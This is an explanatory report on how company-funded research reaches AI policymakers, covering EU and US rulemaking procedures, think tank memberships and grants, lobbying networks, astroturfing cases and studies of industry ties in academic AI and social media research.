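# Industry-Funded Policy Research and Its Influence on AI Safety Rules

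## How AI rules are consulted on, and why it matters who pays for the research

Industry-funded research is policy research paid for, wholly or partly, by companies or trade associations with a stake in a planned rule. It matters in AI regulation because the officials who write the rules know less about the technology than the firms they are about to regulate, so they rely on others for information. Some of it comes directly from the firms, but more comes through think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, some of which take money from the same firms or from foundations with their own views and investments. Readers of such work therefore look for a funder tie, which is any financial link between an author or organisation and an interested party, such as a grant, membership fee, salary, shares or consultancy.

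In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes two problems for officials. Agencies struggle to hire and keep people who understand current machine-learning systems. Even with such people, they cannot see how a company's users behave, how its engineers tune an algorithm once it is in use, or what it gives up when it picks one design over another. Better salaries would help with hiring but would not give agencies this information. Dickinson opposes technology-specific laws in general, so he has a reason to emphasize what legislators cannot know. But Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards against industry influence, describe much the same imbalance in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study of AI policy experts.

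### From proposal to law in the EU

A consultation is a formal stage at which a public body asks for written or oral views on a planned rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost all EU laws. It usually consults on its website before it drafts a major law and again after it adopts the proposal, and anyone may reply. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, where national governments sit. As the Council explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, Parliament prepares its position in committees. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and a committee of ambassadors handles the politically sensitive ones. The proposal becomes law only if both institutions adopt the same text.

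Parliament and the Council mostly agree on a common text in trilogues, informal meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's that the EU treaties do not mention. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term, when 118 of 415 legislative files passed without any. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads Parliament's team, which includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments. Staff from the three institutions settle many technical points in separate meetings. Everyone works from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the evolving compromise.

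Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of trilogue talks. The negotiators must report back to their committee, but an EU court found that this did little for transparency because there are no detailed and uniform minutes. The court also noted that Parliament itself regards trilogues as decisive phases of lawmaking. This secrecy is a serious obstacle to tracing the influence of research. Outsiders can read what a company or think tank filed in the open consultation, but a briefing paper that reaches a negotiator's assistant two years later, while negotiators are still changing the compromise text, may leave no public trace.

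### What the AI Act regulates, and who fills in the detail

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, went through this procedure. Most of it concerns uses of AI, banning some and attaching duties to others. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, the ninth added by a 2026 package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. A separate set of duties covers general-purpose AI models, a category missing from the Commission's original 2021 proposal. The legal definition, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems and products. The model provider is the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market.

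Providers of some of these models have extra duties because the models pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale to everything built on them. The effect may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as the technology advances, and the people best placed to say where it lies work for the providers. As a first approximation, the Act uses the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the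 AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that "a handful of companies" built models of this kind.

The Act states these duties in broad terms. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out how providers can meet them. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter.

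A code of this sort never goes through Parliament, so it matters who takes part in drafting it. Article 56 of the Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and other industry "may support the process". In practice, participation was more open than that wording suggests. When the European Commission (2024) called for participants, it invited providers, firms that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply on the same form, and independent experts did the drafting. Applying is free, but following months of technical drafts takes paid staff time, which a large company can spare more easily than a small charity.

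Technical standards raise the same problem. Expert committees at European standards bodies write them, and the experts' employers generally pay for their time. The law presumes that a company which follows an officially recognised standard complies with the rule behind it. EU lawmakers have tried to make the advice the Commission gets more balanced. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That division does not distinguish non-profits that take company money from those that refuse it.

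### Notice and comment in the United States

In the US, Congress often passes a general statute and leaves a federal agency to write the binding detail. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the default procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It then takes comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days, and reviews them. When it publishes the final rule, it explains the rule's basis and purpose and responds to the comments. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, and an agency must show that the benefits of an economically significant rule justify its costs. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily.

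An agency that ignores a well-documented objection risks losing in court, so a commenter with a good study has some leverage. The cost-benefit requirement also gives leverage to the firms that would bear a rule's costs, since they usually have the best figures on those costs.

Much of US AI policy has been made through a less formal process, however. In a request for information, an agency asks the public for views before any rule exists and need not answer the responses. In February 2025 the White House science office issued one on its planned AI Action Plan, and NITRD, the federal office that helped run it, has posted 10,068 responses. In *AI in every home*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP compared the plan with the roughly 755 responses from organisations. The plan included their widespread requests for AI education, more energy and data centres, and public-private cooperation.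 It left out privacy legislation, limits on high-risk uses, and copyright, which nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual respondents had raised. The plan also gave top priority to "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned, so the administration's own agenda explains at least part of the result. Industry influence could explain some of the rest.

Requests on narrower subjects draw fewer and more expert replies. In January, the Federal Register (2026) published one on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted just over 80 substantive comments. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarized these for the US standards agency NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. With so few comments, a handful of well-funded submissions can make up a noticeable share of the record.

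Sometimes there is no public record, because agencies may issue guidance without notice and comment. In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Conner described what he called a de facto licensing system for AI models, which the Trump administration was running under an unpublished framework.

### Who sends in the research

Most organisations that respond to consultations fall into a few types, and the request on the AI Action Plan drew responses from nearly all of these types. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, listed some of the respondents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security. Think tanks are organisations, usually non-profits, that research public policy and try to get their conclusions adopted by publishing reports, briefing officials, testifying at hearings and filing comments under their own names. Some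 declare a political outlook. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information*, for instance, describes the institute as a research and advocacy group with a free-market perspective and states, without naming the donors, that the comments do not represent any donor's views.

A trade association represents companies that pay to belong to it. Business Roundtable represents the chief executives of large American firms, and the News/Media Alliance represents publishers, whose interests in AI and copyright conflict with those of the model providers. An association lobbies openly for its members, and it may also commission studies from consultants or academics, whose names appear on the cover.

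Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is an academic centre, meaning a university research unit that often depends on outside grants. Its work has the standing of university scholarship, and governments call on its staff as expert witnesses and advisers. The remaining type, the foundation, makes grants with money from a person, a family or a company. Foundations seldom feature much in a consultation themselves, but they shape it beforehand by deciding which think tanks and centres can afford to take part and on which subjects.

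### Framing and capture

Research can influence a rule through framing, even if every statement in it is true. In the standard account, published in 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement and remedy. Suppose a hospital's chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, gives a patient dangerous advice. One paper might treat the unreliable model as the problem, trace it to inadequate testing, blame the model's provider and recommend tests before release. Another might start from the hospital's decision to use a chatbot for medical advice, blame the hospital and recommend rules for medical uses. Both papers could be factually correct, but their recommendations would impose compliance costs on different companies.

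Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials arrived at by themselves and good rules that companies lobbied for. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, and a critic who dislikes a rule can always say that it is against the public interest.

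Capture can also make rules either stricter or weaker. George Stigler, the economist who gave the theory its classic form in 1971, had in mind established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Requiring an expensive licence for every new AI model might do this. Later scholars added cases where companies get rules that are too weak, or no rules. Dickinson's main example, California's 2018 privacy law, has elements of both. He argues that industry groups softened its requirements, and that large firms could absorb the remaining compliance costs more easily than small ones. The second point is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because almost any compliance duty burdens small firms more, whoever wrote it. Dickinson grants that the law expanded users' rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith.

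It is therefore unsafe to infer that a company is public-spirited because it supports a strict rule, or that a rule is good because a company opposes it. Accusations of regulatory capture need the same caution. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of them, particularly those made by companies that stand to gain if the rule fails.

Information capture is a narrower idea that bears most directly on research. It means gaining control over a regulator's decisions by controlling the volume, complexity or selection of the information it receives. A company can do this by withholding what it knows about its models, publicising only favourable cases, or submitting more material than officials can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner developed the concept for American rulemaking, where an agency's duty to consider comments can work against it. Officials who may have to defend a rule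 in court cannot safely ignore large volumes of comments, and groups without technical staff cannot keep up with them.

Industry input can still be legitimate. Wei and colleagues call some of it "both inevitable and desirable", because companies can give regulators technical expertise and information about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. An engineer who runs safety tests can tell an official that a proposed test does not measure what the drafters think it measures, or that it would take a year. Without such advice, officials may write rules that nobody can follow, or that companies can satisfy with paperwork. Dickinson worries about large technology firms, but he does not think legislators should shun them.

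A funding tie does not prove that an author wrote what the funder wanted. Companies can look for researchers who already agree with them, in which case the money affects how widely a view circulates but not the view itself. That may still matter for policy, even though the company did not buy the conclusion. A list of donors shows only who funded the research. To show that the research led to regulatory capture, a critic would also have to establish that the money affected what it said or how widely it circulated, that it then influenced officials, and that the public got a worse rule as a result.

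## How company money reaches think tanks and policy institutes

A company can support a think tank by paying a membership fee, giving a grant for a project, commissioning a report or sponsoring an event. It can also work through a trade association or help set up a new organisation. Its control over the resulting text ranges from very little, when it is one member among many, to nearly complete, when it founded the group.

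### Membership: the example of CEPS

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a Brussels think tank that works on most areas of EU policy and, under contract, helped the Commission organise the drafting of the Code of Practice. CEPS's *Corporate membership* page lists membership at €15,000 a year, or €30,000 for premium members, both before VAT. The cheaper membership includes two private briefings a year from the chief executive or senior researchers, closed-door round tables and a discount on holding a joint event. Premium members get four briefings and can hold one joint event a year for free. All corporate members can give their views on CEPS's research priorities in an annual survey.

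Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were all members of CEPS when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published *Coded for Privileged Access* in 2025. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta also have an indirect link through the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association they belong to, which CEPS lists on its *Institutional Membership* page.

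Members also get free or cheaper seats on CEPS's Task Forces, which are series of closed meetings between companies, officials, academics and civil society groups. Each Task Force ends with a report and recommendations. One that runs from June 2026 to February 2027 covers the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to spread the use of AI in industry and government. Non-member companies pay €4,000 to €10,000, depending on how many sectors they choose (CEPS, 2026). Non-member civil society groups pay €400 to €1,100, and academics pay nothing. Participants comment on drafts and contribute to the recommendations. They can also submit their own passages, but the researchers who write the report approve and edit these and take sole responsibility for the text.

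CEPS sets out its safeguards in *Independence of research*. No corporate donor provides more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income, no research contract may fix findings in advance, and researchers must declare paid outside work that might bear on their research. Members can "in no circumstances" determine research outcomes, recommendations or the agenda of meetings. The promise about the agenda is in tension with the Task Force prospectus, in which CEPS expects members to "steer the research agenda" of the meetings and offers sponsorship to organisations that want "a leading role in shaping the Task Force's agenda and visibility". Members who steer an agenda don't necessarily determine it, and the rapporteurs have the final say, but CEPS is selling some influence over which questions the meetings discuss.

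Companies do not provide most of CEPS's money. In its annual report for 2025, CEPS puts membership fees at 14% of net income and projects for private organisations at 10%, compared with just over 40% from EU institutions and 16% from foundations. Some of the membership fees come from public bodies and non-profits. The 2.5% cap makes it hard for one company to threaten CEPS by leaving, but it does not limit an industry's total contribution, so five technology companies could together provide 12.5%. Membership is also cheap for companies of this size, as five premium memberships would cost €150,000 a year in total.

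### Grants, commissioned studies and events

Some think tanks get much more of their income from funding for particular activities than from membership fees. The European Policy Centre (EPC), also in Brussels, had an income of €5.8 million in 2025. On its *Financing* page, EPC attributes 17% of this to membership fees and 57% to contributions towards its programmes, including events and publications. The contributions came from a wide range of organisations, not only companies, and EPC publishes a list of contributions above €3,000. It says that none of its funding affects its independence.

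A project grant usually specifies the subject of the research but not its conclusions. In 2022 CCIA gave $100,000 to the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, to analyse whether advertising-technology markets "should be regulated like financial markets". Silva, Vranken and Bank also report in *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network* that Amazon and Meta disclose payments to the centre, which did not answer their questions about its funders. American trade associations must list their larger grants on public tax returns, but companies need not, so a grant through an association can be easier to trace than one from a member company.

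A company that commissions a report chooses its author and question, and often decides whether to publish it. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches and campaigns against corporate power, collected examples in *Innovation or irrelevance*. Most concern the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and users. The consultancy Oxera wrote two reports on the law for Amazon and one for CCIA, warning in all three that it would hold back innovation or growth. In a report funded by Google, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, forecast that the EU would lose two million jobs because of new digital rules. The report came out before the European Commission had published its proposals, and a former chief competition economist at the Commission disputed the figures.

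Oxera told SOMO that its conclusions were its own assessment and not the views of any company. That may well be true of each report, but a client has little reason to publish a study that damages its case, so the published studies as a whole can still favor clients' positions. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody lists the unpublished studies.

Event sponsorship may not produce a text. In May 2021 EPC held a discussion, in partnership with Apple, on how the Digital Markets Act would affect small businesses. Apple had no speaker on the programme, but it funds two of the groups on the panel, Allied for Startups and ACT | The App Association. Later that year the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple funds, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with the company. The Atlantic Council confirmed the event to SOMO and said it aimed to bring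 together policymakers, industry leaders and experts. Apple gained time with a senior official at an event hosted by a third party.

### Trade associations and groups that companies set up

Companies that pay dues to a trade association control its positions through its governing bodies, as readers would expect. Readers are more likely to be misled when the association pays someone else. CCIA, for example, paid for a study that predicted heavy losses for European businesses from the Digital Markets Act. Google quoted the study in its lobbying material. The Connected Commerce Council, which says it helps small businesses engage with policymakers, sent SOMO a link to the study when answering questions about its own funding from Google. A reader who saw the same figures in all three places could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

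When companies found a group themselves, they can choose its purpose and staff. Sometimes they do so openly. *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Airbus, ASML, Mistral, SAP and other European firms formed a group to press the Commission's president for faster cuts to EU rules. Its lobbying purpose is clear enough that people are unlikely to mistake it for a research institute.

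Before important votes on the Digital Markets Act, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. According to SOMO, a lobbying firm ran the council and Google paid for its work in the EU. The council replied that its website discloses the partnership with Google. Critics call such campaigns astroturfing because they create the appearance of a grassroots movement.

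### Influence without dictation

By funding authors who already agree with them, companies can change what policymakers read without editing any of it. Suppose ten economists study a planned rule and five think it will do more harm than good. If companies fund four of these sceptics and nobody funds the other side, those four can hire assistants, publish more and attend every hearing. An official who relies on the work they receive will conclude that most economists oppose the rule, though none of the ten has changed their mind.

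SOMO accepts that each funded organisation may believe its own analysis, but argues that companies fund these organisations because the analysis will mostly support them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, called the suggestion that it would have reached other conclusions without their money "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". ITIF denies that funders direct its work, but SOMO's argument does not depend on their doing so, so both could be right. However, SOMO's main reason for thinking that companies choose whom to fund in this way is that companies are not charities. A record of which researchers the companies turned down or stopped funding, and whether those researchers had been more critical, would be better evidence.

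Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. CEPS's *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world* (2025) announced a Task Force on the "aggregate complexity" of EU digital law, noting that the number of such laws had grown from about 20 to 88 in a dozen years. A project that starts from complexity is more likely than one that starts from harm to users to recommend simplification, which most technology companies want. CEPS also acknowledged a growing need for regulation, however.

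The same institute has also studied subjects that are less convenient for its corporate members. In 2025, after the Commission withdrew a planned law on compensation for harm caused by AI, CEPS's *The European approach to liability for the AI Age* called the lack of common EU liability rules "a critical gap", and CEPS set up a Task Force to propose minimum standards. Such rules could make it easier to sue AI companies, but CEPS promised to minimise the regulatory burden, and some companies may prefer one EU standard to 27 national ones. There is no public evidence that members chose either subject.

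Finally, companies can pay to publicise research. Even a sound paper has little effect if it is obscure, but a paper may have much more if officials hear about it at a conference, in a briefing and from a business group. A leaked Google memo about the EU's digital laws, cited by SOMO, proposed to "reset the political narrative" by mobilising allies in universities and think tanks. The memo shows that Google planned to use sympathetic researchers, but not that it told them what to write.

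### Direct control, and how think tanks answer the charge

Direct control means a funder writes, edits or vetoes a text, or punishes an author for it. Few cases are on record, and the organisations involved usually dispute them.

The clearest recent allegation concerns ACT | The App Association, which describes itself as a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies. Silva and colleagues report that in 2023 ACT confirmed that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple. Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant behind-the-scenes role in shaping ACT's positions. ACT told SOMO that its sponsors have no "input or authority" over its positions, and alleged that someone had paid a former employee to make false accusations. Bloomberg's article relied on four former employees, so discrediting one of them would not be enough to discredit the article.

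In 2017 the New York Times reported that New America, a think tank in Washington, had expelled a team that studied monopolies soon after the team's leader publicly praised an EU fine on Google. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt, through his family foundation, had given New America more than $21 million over the years. New America's president denied that Google was the reason and said the team's leader had failed to work openly with colleagues.

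Both stories came out because insiders talked. Most contracts between funders and think tanks are private, and staff who depend on the money have reason to keep quiet, so direct control could be more common than is publicly known. It could also be rare because a company that has chosen a sympathetic institute would gain little from editing its papers and would risk a scandal.

Think tanks commonly defend their independence by saying that they have many donors and could manage without any one of them. The Centre for European Reform, which depends largely on private-sector donations, makes this point in its integrity statement (CER 2022). It also says that its director and senior colleagues decide what it publishes, that researchers must never lobby for particular donors, and that it does not impose "lines to take" on staff. Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, writes its integrity rules into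 researchers' contracts and has an independent committee evaluate its work every three years, according to its *Transparency* page. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members include both regulators and the companies they regulate, says it gives the two groups equal representation and rights (CERRE 2021).

These rules protect against a single donor who threatens to withdraw, but they work less well when the donors want the same thing, as large technology companies often do when the EU proposes to regulate all of them. Giving regulators equal rights helps more, because it brings in members with different interests.

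Think tanks also point to work that their funders disliked. ITIF told SOMO that it had criticised major technology companies and supported reforms they opposed. Such examples are good evidence that funders do not approve every paper. They are weaker evidence about an institute's work as a whole, since an institute could occasionally criticise its funders and still side with them on the rules that matter most to them.

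### The network in Brussels

Three campaign groups, SOMO, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, have done much of the public work of mapping the companies' allies in Brussels. SOMO is open about its aims. It offers *The Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, the 2026 series that includes its EU article, as a resource for groups "who are trying to fight back", and *Recoding the system* urges society to reject technology companies' funding of think tanks. SOMO draws on official documents, leaks, press reports and interviews with academics, lawyers and activists. Its spending figures come from companies' own declarations, so readers can use them without sharing SOMO's politics. Readers should be more cautious about its explanations of why laws changed, which rely heavily on interviews with fellow campaigners.

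The published totals for lobbying budgets differ because they cover different groups:

| Who is counted | Declared yearly spending on EU lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | More than €35 million (2025) | SOMO |
| The 23 largest spenders in the technology sector | €73 million (May 2026) | LobbyControl |
| All 733 registered digital industry groups | €151 million (October 2025) | TechCentral.ie |

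The middle figure comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). It is 58% higher than in 2020 and slightly above the €66.75 million for finance. The largest figure had been €113 million two years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). These totals cover lobbying money and don't show how much went to think tanks. The declarations are also unreliable. LobbyControl discarded 16 of 189 large corporate entries across all sectors as implausibly high, and suspects that some big lobby groups report too little.

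Access to officials is easier to count. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), citing a Financial Times analysis, reports that Google has had 302 meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European elections, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the American companies with the most Commission meetings since 2025.

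The best count of organisations in the network comes from workshops that the Commission held in March 2024 on compliance with the Digital Markets Act. Silva and colleagues went through nearly 4,000 registrations and linked one in five to the companies under scrutiny, not counting the companies' own employees. These registrants came from 34 law firms, 22 lobbying firms, 17 trade associations, 10 economic consultancies and 8 think tanks. Eight of the nine think tanks that attended took money from the companies.

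The article originally claimed that most of these participants had hidden their links. According to a later correction, the Commission had supplied incomplete documents, and many participants had declared an affiliation. The correction doesn't change the counts, but it makes the accusation of secrecy much weaker. The total also combines very different relationships. A law firm that defends Apple in court owes it loyalty, while a think tank that collects membership fees from Apple and dozens of others does not. The workshops were about competition rules, so the numbers are only a rough guide to who works on AI.

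Apple, Allied for Startups, Chamber of Progress and DigitalEurope disputed claims by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google and Meta did not respond.

### Company-backed groups and American AI laws

In the US, the companies spend more on lobbying than in Brussels. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025 and Amazon $17.89 million, and the leading technology and AI companies together passed $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Campaigners have also built tools to follow the indirect money. The Tech Oversight Project's *Lobbying Tracker* draws each company's trade associations and think tanks as circles around it. The size of a circle shows how much that group has spent on federal lobbying since 2020, not how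 much the company paid it.

Much of the recent lobbying has been over state laws. In 2025 California's legislature considered the Automated Decisions Safety Act, which would have required developers to test automated decision systems for discrimination and users of the systems to disclose them. Technology companies lobbied against the bill directly and through the trade associations TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the Business Software Alliance, to which Microsoft belongs. One person who was there, and who sympathised with the bill, estimated to SOMO, for *The United States*, that about a hundred people were lobbying in the Capitol in the last days of the session and that half had come to stop it.

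Companies and investors have also funded campaigns over federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for election spending, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports one national framework instead of differing state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of an AI safety bill in New York, when he ran for Congress. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements in favor of a national framework.

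In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Such groups buy advertising and support candidates more than they produce research, but they bring think tanks' arguments to voters and legislators. Because their funders disagree, a reader can't predict which side something will take just from knowing that an AI company paid for it.

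## How company money reaches universities, and whether it changes findings

Companies support university researchers and think tanks with grants, jobs and sponsorship. They also control the most capable models, data about users and very large amounts of computing power, all of which AI researchers need. A professor with a secure salary and no company grant may still need a company's permission to do a study.

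### Grants, posts, conferences and computers

The simplest form of company funding is a grant to a professor or a fellowship for a doctoral student. Companies sometimes fund research jointly with public funders. Amazon, for example, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation, as Abdalla and Abdalla report in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021).

Some researchers hold dual appointments at a company and a university or research institute. Around 2020, the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, included a vice-president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Governments provided most of the institute's money, and industry provided about a third. Abdalla and Abdalla say the institute stayed largely quiet about ethical problems involving its funders, but acknowledge that the funding may not have been the reason.

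Companies also sponsor conferences. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had at least two large technology companies in its top tier of sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, took money from Google in each of its first three years. Sponsors do not pick the papers. Workshop organisers choose speakers and topics, and all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

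Company money has since spread beyond computer science. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) describe technology companies paying for labs, centres, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics and neighbouring fields. Both are philosophers who study how industries influence science, and they launched an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure.

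University researchers can avoid company grants more easily than company technology. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, which someone else had already trained on a large body of data, and companies had made nearly all of these models. Few university groups could have trained their own, since even a modest one cost more than $1 million. According to the paper, this reliance does not prove capture. An academic who downloads a company's model owes the company nothing, but can only study the kinds of model that companies choose to release.

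### How many researchers have ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, which first appeared in 2020, is the best-known attempt to count ties between academics and technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco-industry programme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searched their CVs and personal websites for ties to 14 companies. Many professors had posted too little information there to determine whether they had such ties.

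| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known | Any known tie, as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because it rests on 33 people and leaves out 16 whose funding was unknown. It also counts any internship, consultancy or student fellowship, however long ago. Professors who had written about ethics did not differ from AI professors in general on direct funding, so the data do not suggest that companies singled out ethicists. All four departments are also among the richest and most prominent in the field, where company money tends to concentrate.

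The comparison with tobacco is weaker than the count. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal papers, which showed company lawyers refusing to fund any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Nobody has comparable records for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot show intent. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a smoker's death. They chose the comparison partly because early readers could not see how funding might sway research until the mention of tobacco provoked a "negative gut reaction", which may be effective at getting readers' attention but is not evidence about AI companies.

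Newer counts cover many more papers and give lower figures, mainly because they use narrower definitions. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found company funding acknowledged in about 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, with a peak of 11% in 2020. Public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language technology, 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Both methods undercount, because acknowledgements miss funding that authors leave out and affiliations miss academics with company grants. Most of these papers are technical, and few mention regulation.

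### Shaping the evidence without faking it

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can distort what is known about its products even if every published result is accurate. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than today's AI models.

A company can choose which of its own studies to publish. Facebook staff published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The platform had presumably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper about one that failed. Companies can also withhold unfavorable findings. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that, they alleged, showed the company hiding research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have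 been to protect minors' privacy.

Study design gives researchers more room for choice. In one paper on Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that would arise by chance up to 10% of the time if there were no real effect. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that would arise by chance 1.5% of the time if there were no real effect. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, it treated this result as not significant, though the 10% standard would have counted it as an effect. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the objection is that benefits faced an easier test than harms.

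In universities, as in think tanks, companies can fund people whose work already suits them, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". They also describe "industrial distraction", where a company funds sound research on causes of a problem other than its own products. Coca-Cola, for instance, funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on prompts that discourage users from sharing false posts. This research directs attention to users' behaviour and away from platform design.

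Independent researchers could correct errors in company-funded research if they had the data. Social media companies gave academics fairly wide access in the mid-2010s, then cut it back. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. Privacy justifies some limits, but a company can also use them to avoid scrutiny. AI companies have similar control over records of how people use their models.

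Some academics do get access, but on the company's terms. Meta worked on the 2020 election studies with two lead academics who already had ties to it, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which the academics' papers did not mention when they were published. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of the project, argues that outsiders cannot properly replicate or review findings that depend on a platform's own categories and data. The academics had published their research plans in advance, but such plans cannot guard against changes the company makes to the platform.

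### Ties in published social media research

Several of the same researchers then measured how common such ties are. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. 49% of the papers had at least one such author, but only 20% of the papers themselves showed any link to industry. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie.

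A paper counts toward the 49% if even one of its authors had a tie, and only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost every author with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's work, and about a third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals published.

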